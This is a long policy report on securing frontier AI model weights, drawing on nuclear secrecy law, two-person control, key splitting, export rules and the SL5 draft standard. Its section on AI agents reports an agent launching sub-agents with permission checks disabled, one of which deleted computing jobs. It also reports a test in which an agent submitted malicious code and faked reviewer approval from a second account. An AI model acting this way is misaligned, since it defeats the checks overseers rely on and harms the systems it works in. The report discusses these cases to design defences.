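At 3,000 characters a page, Hansen's letter came to about 54 kilobytes, and the weights file is some 37 million times larger. Weights are therefore physically easier to keep secret than a weapon design, because a hobbyist could not reconstruct the file from interviews and a newspaper could not print it.

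Controls on nuclear material limited who could build a bomb even if its design leaked, and AI weights have no comparable protection. Someone who learned Morland's principles still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which the 1946 act had made a government monopoly, while a thief who has the weights needs only computers, which many governments and companies already own. The theft of weights therefore does more immediate damage than the disclosure of a bomb's design principles.

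The monopoly also made nuclear secrecy easier to maintain. Almost everyone who needed the secrets worked for the government or under contract to it, and nuclear weapons were not a commercial product. AI developers, by contrast, make money by putting copies of the weights in many data centers and letting the public query them.

A training method is the AI secret most like Morland's, because a researcher can memorize it and take it to another company. The born-secret rule would therefore suit research ideas better than weights, but ideas are much harder to control, as the *Progressive* case showed.

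### What current law can reach

The Atomic Energy Act could apply to a model that contains nuclear weapon information. Zhang and Henderson think published weights might be born secret if users could extract such information from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only an answer containing the information would be born secret. They also warn that developers who have publicly predicted nuclear risks from their models would struggle to argue that they had no reason to expect harm.

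This would do little to protect the weights from spies, though. The developer could remove the nuclear information from the training data, and the act would no longer apply to the resulting model, which would be just as valuable to steal. The ATOMIC Act, a House bill that Deseret News (2026) described in August, has a similarly narrow purpose. It would have the Energy Department's laboratories test AI systems for nuclear risks before public release.

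The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers inventions made without government involvement. If a defense agency says that publishing a patent would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can claim compensation. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device, and the government withdrew it within months after he protested publicly. The act could apply to a patent application for a new training method or chip, but developers keep their weights as trade secrets instead of trying to patent them.

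Export controls have reached frontier models more directly. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most powerful models. According to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*, the company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it had to cut off access more broadly. The order controlled who could use the models, not how well the company guarded the files. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that such an order may also fail if it comes after a release, particularly when the weights are already known.

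### What a new law would have to settle

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has the authority to classify AI research or restrict the publication of weights, so Congress would have to grant it explicitly. They reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute because its purpose is to secure supplies, and weights are easy to copy. A statute modeled on Restricted Data would also have to answer several questions that the nuclear version could mostly avoid:

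- Which models does it cover? A physicist knows when a calculation concerns a bomb, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it. A rule based on ability can't make a model secret from birth unless it treats every large training run as secret from the start.
- Which copies count? The law would need a position on compressed versions, fine-tuned versions, late checkpoints and partial files.
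- Are the model's answers secret too? The phrase "all data concerning" would, if Congress copied it, cover every reply to a customer.
- Who may handle the weights? A Q clearance for everyone near them would exclude most foreign staff and many employees of cloud companies.
- When does the secrecy end? A model that leads the field today may be ordinary in two years, so an expiry date would make more sense than the indefinite protection of Restricted Data.

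Free speech law would probably permit restrictions on weights more readily than restrictions on research. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine reads. In a 1990s case on encryption software, an appeals court treated readable source code as expression but didn't extend that reasoning to object code. The law is more likely to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other.

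An order to stop someone from publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, which blocks speech in advance. The government would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought this would be difficult because AI had not yet caused any comparable destruction. The government has better evidence now, but a judge would still want to know what harm a particular paper would do.

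The constitutional protection is therefore weakest for the weights, which most frontier developers already want to keep secret. For those developers, a statute would mainly impose security standards and inspectors that they can't refuse. The statute would matter more to a developer that wanted to publish its weights, but it would have to stop the release in advance. A court can't recall a file after thousands of people have downloaded it, just as Warren couldn't recall *The Press Connection*.

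American law also can't stop a foreign laboratory from training an equivalent model. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. Secrecy may have slowed its spread, but the need for nuclear material and heavy industry probably slowed it at least as much. Chinese developers already train capable models and publish the weights of many of them, so American secrecy would delay other countries much less.

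### Proposals to classify AI

In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once classified areas of physics, but no such order followed.

Mark and Scher describe the option in more detail, as an example and not as a priority they endorse. Agencies could classify AI research, including research done outside the government, and researchers could publish only what those agencies released. Models would instead need a license for release, so the proposal doesn't treat weights as born secret even though it takes the Atomic Energy Act as its precedent.

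Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), draws on nuclear safety rules rather than nuclear secrecy. It would have agencies publish hazard levels for AI, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, with required safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, providing the outside inspection that voluntary standards lack. This seems a better use of the nuclear precedent than classifying the technology.

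The government has been secretive about its own tests of AI models. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up classified benchmarking to identify the most capable models, according to the America First Policy Institute. In August the White House said that its voluntary framework for evaluating models was ready but wouldn't disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but when the whole framework is secret, outsiders can't judge whether the government has set a reasonable threshold.

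Zhang and Henderson raise an objection to controlling information at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, the government might do better to focus on later steps, which for bombs could mean guarding the plutonium. Classification would also keep out independent researchers who look for faults in models, and a developer might welcome secrecy that hid its failures along with its methods.

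### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Scientists have also kept dangerous findings secret without any law requiring it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it, according to a history that Mark and Scher quote. AI developers made a similar choice in 2026.

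In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using the model. One weakened a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them was a normal way to help cryptographers build better systems.

The later findings were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they had used, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around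 their most capable models. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer government standards were unaffected.

The secrecy is meant to give organizations time to switch to those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Morland's article, because the switch will eventually make the secret much less dangerous. But the two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third laboratory could too.

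The discoveries also make the weights more sensitive, because a spy who couldn't get the written methods might steal the model that found them and use it to rediscover them.

The companies held back partly because of government pressure. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause this kind of research, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the results. VandeHei wasn't sure that all of the companies had stopped. The next day Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cited Reuters in reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, Anthropic as early as October.

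The NSA is now considering firmer rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI, give the agency a first look at important findings, and limit what commercial users can do. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts say such controls would harm national security. These critics have a point, because defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do, and clearances can take most of a year and are unavailable to noncitizens.

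Voluntary secrecy worked quickly here because only a few companies had the results and they were willing to cooperate. Secrecy would be much harder to impose on someone unwilling. No equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covers cryptography, so a professor who found the same weakness with a publicly available model would have no clear duty to tell the NSA before publishing it.

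## Two-person control and nuclear custody

The Atomic Energy Act protects knowledge about nuclear weapons, while a simpler rule protects the weapons themselves by forbidding anyone to be alone with one. A developer could adopt this rule more easily than most other government security rules because few people need to handle a weights file. Anthropic and OpenAI already use versions of it. The protection it gives depends on whether the second person pays attention and whether anyone can bypass the approval.

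### Two people who can catch each other

Whenever someone has authorized access to an American nuclear weapon, at least two qualified people must be present. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, ranks this as the most important part of procedural security. The US Air Force requires each member of the team to:

- hold a certification under the personnel reliability program;
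- know the safety and security requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized act promptly;
- have completed nuclear safety and security training;
- have an assignment to that particular task.

The ability to detect a wrong act is the most useful of these requirements and probably the hardest to meet. A guard who does not understand the wiring could at best report what a technician did, without knowing whether it was wrong.

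A no-lone zone is an area where nobody may be alone. Air Force staff must report a violation whenever a lone person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person touches nothing. The rule does not apply in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon's security, but war plan exercises don't count as emergencies, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. In missile silos, the equipment also enforces two-person control. A launch requires two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in time, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains.

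### Reliability checks, locks and inventories

Two-person control gives little protection if neither person is dependable, so the Defense and Energy departments run reliability programs on top of ordinary clearances. Under the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), the Defense Department's program covers people who control access to weapons as well as those who handle them. Candidates go through a medical evaluation, a personnel file review, a qualifications check and an interview, and their superiors then reassess them periodically. People can lose their nuclear duties because of poor judgment or ill health, even if they have done nothing disloyal.

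A developer could copy most of this for the few people who can export weights. The medical part is harder to copy, because American disability law lets employers ask only the health questions that the job justifies.

Use-control locks address the possibility that both people are disloyal. A permissive action link prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Missile and submarine crews also need a code from outside before they can launch, so a crew that agreed to act on its own would still lack the code. Some weapons can also detect tampering and destroy their own critical components, though the Department of Defense doesn't install every feature on every weapon.

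Department of Defense policy also bars people with access to Sigma 14 from any two-person team that could reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is an Energy Department compartment for information about weaknesses that someone could exploit to set off a weapon without authorization, so the rule keeps the people who know most about those weaknesses away from the weapons.

Custodians track individual weapons by serial number and record each transfer. The military services also inspect every unit that stores, maintains or transports nuclear weapons, normally at least once every 24 months. An inventory works well for warheads because a stolen one is missing from the count. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so a count of files can find stray copies on the developer's own machines but not the stolen copy. The developer also needs a record of every time a person or program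 reads the file.

### Splitting a cryptographic key

The government applies the same principle to its most sensitive encryption keys, where it is called two-person integrity. The keys are typically kept in a safe with two combination locks, and no one person knows both combinations. A developer could protect the keys to its encrypted weights the same way.

Split knowledge means dividing a key so that nobody knows all of it. For a 256-bit key, a computer can generate a random 256-bit number as one share and combine it mathematically with the key to produce the other. Neither share reveals anything by itself, but losing either one makes the key unrecoverable.

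A k-of-n scheme avoids this by creating n shares, any k of which are enough. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Suppose that the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it:

1. Pick a random slope, say 4, and draw the line y = 7 + 4x.
2. Give the custodians one point each: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19).
3. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7.

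One point alone doesn't reveal the secret, because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring three custodians takes a curve with one more term, and each further custodian required adds another. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so a single share gives no hint of the secret.

The key is vulnerable when the custodians combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one machine. A hardware security module reduces this risk. This tamper-resistant device stores the key and uses it internally, so the custodians can authorize an operation without seeing the key. Padala points out in *Insider threat collusion resistance* that a 2-of-3 scheme adds little protection against physical threats if all three custodians work in the same office.

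### The same rules for a weights file

| Nuclear or key-handling rule | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Two people who can each detect a wrong act | An approver who understands the request checks it before anyone decrypts or exports the file |
| No-lone zones | Technicians enter the data hall in pairs, and the security team investigates any period when one person could have copied the weights alone |
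| Launch codes from outside | A hardware module under another team's control releases the key only after k-of-n approval |
| Components that destroy themselves | Servers erase keys and weights from memory when someone opens the case |
| The Sigma 14 exclusion | Engineers who maintain the approval system have no access to weights |
| Inventories and inspections | A separate team compares the log of every read with the list of approved requests |

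Suppose an engineer needs to send a new model to another site. She names the file, the destination and the reason. The system picks an approver, who confirms with the other site that it expects the file. A hardware module then encrypts a copy that only the receiving site's module can decrypt. A logging machine that neither the engineer nor the approver administers records each step, and the permission expires that evening.

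The military also plans to recapture a stolen weapon by force if its other defenses fail. An AI developer has no comparable way to recover copied weights, so anyone must get approval before accessing them.

### What developers say they do

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier model security* reported that the company was introducing two-party controls. By May 2025, an employee who wanted access to weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expired automatically after a limited period. Anthropic expected this to reduce the chance that an attacker who took over one account could reach the weights. It was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them.

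This system seems to protect better against stolen accounts than against disloyal employees. Anthropic's security standard at the time excluded "sophisticated" insiders, a category that included anyone who could request temporary access to systems that process weights. The company was therefore not claiming to withstand the people who use the approval system. It also did not specify in its 2025 description whether employees can choose their own approvers, which greatly affects the risk of collusion.

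Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still listed two-party approval among the company's controls, according to ai.rud.is. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company has since reduced standing access to systems that contain weights. Its current safety policy goes further in its recommendations to the industry, calling for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Two-party approval does not stop an executive who can order a subordinate to approve a request.

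OpenAI described a similar system in 2024. Access to storage that holds weights required approval from more than one person, and permissions expired.

The SL5 draft adopts dual authorization, which NIST's high baseline omits, and emphasizes its use for operations on protected models and their keys. At least one of the two people must be a custodian at the company's highest vetting level. Thiergart and colleagues want software or split keys to enforce the rule, so that it doesn't depend on people choosing to follow it. They consider dual authorization particularly important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries. But the draft lets each company choose which commands need two people.

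### The chance of collusion

Suppose 500 employees have privileged access, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that none of them does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 60.6 percent. The chance that exactly one does is 500 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹⁹, or 30.3 percent. That leaves 9 percent for two or more.

| People with access | At least one spy | At least two | At least three |
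|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.015% |

Requiring two people instead of one cuts the risk at the larger company from 39 to 9 percent. Also reducing the group from 500 people to 100 lowers it to half a percent, which is less than the risk with three approvers and all 500 people. The 0.1 percent is an assumption, since nobody outside the intelligence services knows the real figure.

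The 9 percent figure also holds only if two spies can find each other and approve each other's requests. If the company instead divides its staff at random into 250 fixed pairs, the chance that a given pair consists of two spies is one in a million. The chance that at least one of the 250 pairs does is about 0.025 percent.

Fixed pairs have a serious weakness, though, because an intelligence service that has recruited one engineer can identify her partner and target him. If it recruits the partner 10 percent of the time, the chance of a fully compromised pair rises about 200-fold, to roughly 5 percent. Friends, couples and people who share a grievance are also more likely to act together than the calculation assumes.

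Drawing a new approver at random for each request is therefore better, as long as the requester can't reject the choice. NIST similarly suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Even then, a patient spy could submit plausible requests until the system picked her accomplice. With 499 possible approvers, she would have an even chance of success after about 346 requests. A company can counter this by limiting the number of requests and investigating anyone who often withdraws them.

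### Six warheads at Minot

Two-person rules can also fail without any spies. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where the Air Force was retiring them. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The bomber sat on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day. It sat there for hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody in charge knew the warheads were gone.

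The missiles hung from two racks of six, and several groups should have caught the mistake. The airmen in the storage area didn't examine every missile. Neither the crew that towed the racks to the bomber nor the crew that loaded them completed its check. The control center could have looked up the status of the racks but didn't. The bomber's navigator inspected only the rack with the dummies. In June 2008 the Air Force's civilian head and its top general resigned under pressure, partly because of the incident.

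If five independent checks each missed a mistake 10 percent of the time, all five would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if everyone relies on the first check, all five fail whenever it does, which is one time in ten. The airmen at Minot had handled many harmless missiles, and each group had reason to think another had already checked.

An approver who has seen 200 legitimate requests for weights is in a similar position. A developer could test its approvers by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse, such as an export to a site that doesn't exist, and counting how many they catch. The Defense Department similarly tests its physical defenses with exercises in which one force attacks and another defends.

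### Administrators and automatic accounts

An approval system protects weights only from people who have to use it. An administrator who runs the system may be able to create a second account and approve his own request, and an administrator who runs the storage may be able to read the file directly. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of secret files. To prevent both kinds of bypass, a developer can require two people from separate teams for any change to the approval system, and keep the encryption keys in hardware that the storage administrators don't control.

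Some of the administrators may work for another company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic is unlikely to withstand corporate spies at the cloud companies that host its weights. Anthropic requires its partners to have access approvals and insider threat protections. But an approval step in Anthropic's own software can't stop someone who controls the machine it runs on, so the partner's administrators need a two-person rule as well.

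Service accounts, which programs use to log in, are another gap. A serving cluster needs one to load the weights whenever a machine restarts, often when nobody is available to approve it. Anyone who steals the account's credentials, or can change the program that uses them, may get the weights without making a request, so the second person has to review the code instead of requests. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code and a cryptographic signature on each change. A developer should also tie each service account to particular machines so that stolen credentials don't work elsewhere.

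### AI agents that ask for approval

AI agents make far more requests than people do. If a developer's agents ask for 10,000 approvals a day and each takes 30 seconds to consider, reviewing them takes 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but Anthropic also found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

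People who tire of approving requests may turn the checks off. In one incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

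An AI agent can also fake the second person's approval. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models with internet access and their usual safeguards removed. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used another account it controlled to make it look as if someone had approved the change. A system that only counts approving accounts would accept this, but requiring a physical security key for each approval would make the deception much harder.

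A second AI agent acting as the approver would handle the volume, but two copies of the same model are a poor substitute for two people. A hidden instruction that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other, so they are not independent in the way the collusion figures assume. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as an insider threat. Their first draft has no measures specific to this threat, although they expect the defenses against states to help.

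Limiting what agents can do is more promising than asking people to approve each action. Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into this approach, using isolated environments and restrictions on outgoing data. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* advises companies to establish whose identity an agent uses for each action, since an agent that uses an administrator's login has the administrator's powers. For weights, the simplest policy is to give agents no credentials that can read or export the raw file. The few tasks that require such access would go to two people, who would have time to read each request.

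## Two documents that combine the regimes for AI

Each regime so far covers part of what a developer needs, but none was written for model weights. Since January 2025, two documents have combined parts of several regimes for AI. The first, a US export rule, had legal force and provided for outside assessors, but the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The second, the SL5 draft, plans for a much stronger attacker but is not binding.

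### The January 2025 export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep them private (BIS, 2025).

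The security conditions are in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. They applied to "validated end users", data center companies that BIS approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. Companies from the United States and a list of allies could apply. Companies from most other countries could also apply if their government had an arrangement with the United States. Companies from Macau, or from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could not.

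The duties therefore fell on whoever ran the data center and wanted the approval. A developer that rented its computers had no duties under the supplement, though the company it rented from might. A developer that trained and served its models entirely in the United States did not need to apply.

It is less clear how far the security conditions applied to an approved company's sites in its home country. One paragraph applies FedRAMP High to the company's data centers without saying which ones. Another, on where the company may store weights, seems to attach the conditions only to sites outside the United States and the listed allies. If they applied only to those sites, a developer could have kept its newest models in an American research cluster that the rule didn't cover. The supplement also exempted intentional publication, so a developer could still release its weights to the public.

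### What the rule borrowed

Most of the conditions came from regimes that already existed:

| Subject | Condition | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of weights | High for confidentiality, integrity and availability | FIPS 199 |
| Computer security | Controls consistent with FedRAMP High, plus nine named ones | SP 800-53 and FedRAMP |
| Assessment | Yearly attestation by an outside firm that had already certified a FedRAMP High service | FedRAMP |
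| Building | Three sections of the Defense Department's SCIF criteria, no windows around the servers, and roving guards or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response | SCIF rules |
| Owners | No foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) linked to Macau or an embargoed country | Industrial security program |
| Staff | Vetting for unescorted access, and an insider threat program | Partly a guide from the cybersecurity agency CISA |
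| Access to weights | Dedicated storage devices, and limits on the output of every interface | New |

BIS set the FIPS 199 rating itself, so a company could not rate its own weights too low. But the high availability rating would have required controls that a moderate rating lets a company drop, such as sending backups to a second site, which would have given the company another copy of the weights to guard. BIS gave the same rating to proprietary training techniques, which most of the other regimes do not cover unless the government owns them.

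The nine named controls are a strange selection. They cover:

- access based on a person's role (AC-3(7));
- practical exercises in security training (AT-2(1));
- attempts to break into the building (CA-8(3));
- a list of forbidden software (CM-7(4));
- limits on who may install software (CM-11(2));
- a security operations center (IR-4(14));
- guards at entrances around the clock (PE-3(3));
- a budget for security (PM-3);
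- security rules for contractors' staff (PS-7).

The break-in tests and the operations center would have been improvements, but PS-7 is already in every NIST baseline. CM-7(4), which blocks only programs on a forbidden list, is weaker than the high baseline's CM-7(5), which blocks every program that isn't on an approved list. The nine do not include dual authorization.

BIS took the factors for its ownership test from the industrial security rules and added others, such as the company's financial health and any record of unauthorized technology transfer. But the industrial security rules cover investors from any foreign country, and under them a remedy usually lets the company continue. The BIS test covered only ties to Macau and the embargoed countries, and the supplement offers no remedy for a company that has them. State funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have invested in American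 developers, and those investments would not have counted against the developers.

The staff rules didn't require citizenship or a government clearance, so a Chinese citizen who had spent her whole career in California could have passed. A company had to refuse unescorted access to anyone on a US sanctions list and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies based in those places needed extra checks. The ban on former government employees would have covered an American who had once worked for a Chinese ministry. These rules avoid most of the harm that a citizens-only rule would do to a developer, but they would do little against a spy with a clean employment history.

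BIS could inspect a company's records and facilities, and a company that broke the conditions could lose its approval and therefore its easiest supply of chips. This penalty was stronger than those in most of the other regimes because every large data center company needs chips, while the threat of losing a federal contract matters only to companies that sell to the government.

### The six-month test

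The rule's most original condition concerns interfaces, the routes by which a person or program can reach the weights directly or indirectly. It works in three steps:

1. The operator reviews each interface and works out how much data it has to send out to do its job.
2. The operator monitors the output and caps it at that rate.
3. If someone could extract the weights at that rate in six months or less, the interface may offer only a narrow API, a fixed set of requests such as asking the model a question or fine-tuning it. The operator must also secure the API against extraction.

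For a two-terabyte file, the threshold is about one megabit per second. A monitoring screen that sends out a tenth of that would need only a cap. A public chat service would be well over the threshold, so its customers could send questions but couldn't reach any files. An administrator's tool for copying files at full network speed would also be over it, so the operator would have to slow the tool down or replace it. Either change would partly make up for the lack of dual authorization, because an administrator acting alone could no longer copy the file quickly.

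Control SC-7(10) in SP 800-53 already directs organizations to prevent exfiltration but leaves them to decide how. BIS added a measurable limit, but its test has flaws. It treats each interface separately, so an operator with five interfaces just under the limit could pass, even though a thief using all five would have the whole file in about five weeks. The operator also decides how much output each interface legitimately needs. Read literally, the test also applies to the cable between the storage and the accelerators, which must carry the whole file quickly whenever a server loads the model. BIS presumably meant only the routes that people and outside software use, but the text contains no such exception.

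The yearly outside attestation covered only the SP 800-53 requirements. The limits on interfaces are in a separate paragraph, which makes the operator responsible for them. They were the one condition BIS wrote specifically to stop the theft of weights, but nobody outside the company would have had to check them unless BIS chose to audit it.

### How the rule ended

BIS gave companies 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with the computer, building and personnel security conditions. Industry and allied governments objected, and on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, whose policies it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

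The text stayed in the regulations after the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that one version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one. The department later explained that it had only begun the process. The January 2026 deadline for the main security conditions passed without enforcement.

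BIS first tried to replace the 2025 rule by sending a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported. On May 12, GAO found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. When the customs reference site CustomsMobile last checked for updates on August 26, it still showed the full text of BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains several pages of security requirements that officials had orders not to enforce.

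On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The new rule removed most of the old one, including the export category for model weights, but kept a few provisions on chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Supplement No. 10 came entirely from the 2025 rule, so it was presumably removed too. Even if some of it remains, its conditions on weights no longer apply to any category of models.

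What replaced the 2025 rule is a set of separate measures on who may get chips and computing power:

- In January 2026, BIS (2026) began to consider license applications for China case by case for chips such as NVIDIA's H200, if the applicant met certain conditions. Previously it had presumed that it would refuse them.
- In July, BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies access to advanced chips without a license.
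- The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. It also requires one for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists restores the security conditions for weights. The closest thing to a successor is section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act, which applies to developers through Defense Department purchases and has not yet led to a published framework. The November rule is open for public comment until January 19, 2027, so a developer or think tank that wanted the conditions back could ask for them in a comment.

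### Who wrote the SL5 draft, and against whom

Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and an author identified only as Guy wrote version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025. The task force's technical group has about 100 people from AI developers, government and data center companies, and a second group of senior security figures advises on direction.

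Thiergart and colleagues thank, among others, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, the head of OpenAI's security team, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. This suggests that the draft reflects what developers and former officials think is possible. However, Thiergart and colleagues note that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the whole document. The draft also doesn't commit those people's employers to anything, and it names no company that has agreed to adopt it.

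The draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. They have years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and the use of infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. That budget is about 13 times the reported cost of training GPT-4, so stealing a model like that would cost far more than building one. The assumption makes more sense for the draft's main case, a developer close to fully automating its own AI research, because a state that stole that developer's best model could use it to build the next one.

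Under the SL5 draft, the developer decides which models need this protection. The draft defines "covered models" as those that pass capability thresholds the developer has chosen, whereas BIS defined the category in its rule. A developer following the draft could set its threshold just above its current best model and have no covered models. The draft also protects more than the BIS rule does, including research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into the model, and the answers that come out.

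### Forty-three controls that take years to prepare

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It contains 43 controls from 10 of the catalog's 20 families, although one of them, an inventory of suppliers, comes from NIST's separate guide to supply chain security. Fourteen of the 43 concern buying equipment and managing suppliers, and 11 concern networks and communications.

The draft deliberately omits audit, incident response and several other families of controls. Its 43 controls therefore impose no general duty to log access to the weights or to plan for a break-in. The draft starts instead with measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. The finished standard is intended to build on Defense Department impact level 6 (IL6), which itself draws on FedRAMP High and on the government's instructions for choosing controls for national security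 systems. The rules for buildings come from ICD 705. A later version will show the source of each requirement.

Accelerators are the clearest example of a long lead time. In an ordinary server, the main processor and its software, together called the host, manage the accelerator. An intruder who takes over the host may therefore be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The draft requires accelerators in a Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, to protect themselves from their own host:

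1. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator keeps its keys in a part of the chip that the host can't read.
2. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant memory before it decrypts anything.
3. It runs only signed code, and encrypts whatever it sends to other accelerators.
4. It encrypts its results before it lets the host back into that memory.

The accelerator must also resist physical tampering. It must be able to prove its identity and show which software it started with, so that another machine can check both before sending it any weights.

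Developers can't add these features to a finished chip, so they would have to persuade chip companies to include them before the designs go to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area of the host's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks. They say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

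The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If a developer began planning a data hall in December 2026 and followed the usual schedule for a SCIF, the hall would be ready in time, but the chips might not be.

The draft covers networks and accelerators in detail, but for 10 of the 14 controls on purchasing and suppliers it mostly refers the reader to NIST's supply chain guide, which NIST wrote for organizations in general. It fills in values for 19 of the 43 controls but leaves some of the most important values blank, including how often a developer must test its defenses against exfiltration.

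### The two documents compared

| | 2025 export rule | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | No stated level of skill; particular concern about people and owners tied to Macau, China and other embargoed countries | About 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion and a state's resources |
| Who has to comply | Data center companies approved to receive chips | Nobody; any developer may adopt it |
| Models covered | A category that BIS defined | Models that the developer designates |
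| Main sources | FedRAMP High, SCIF building criteria, industrial security rules | SP 800-53 and ICD 705, with IL6 to follow |
| Legal force | Binding on paper, never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | None |
| Assessor | An outside firm every year for the SP 800-53 controls; BIS could audit the rest | The company's own security officers accredit its buildings; no outside assessor |
| Penalty | Loss of approval and access to chips | None |
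| What it had to invent | A six-month extraction test for each interface | Weight Enclaves with a hardware cap on outgoing data, requirements for accelerators that shut out their host, private vetting tiers, screening of training data for attacks |

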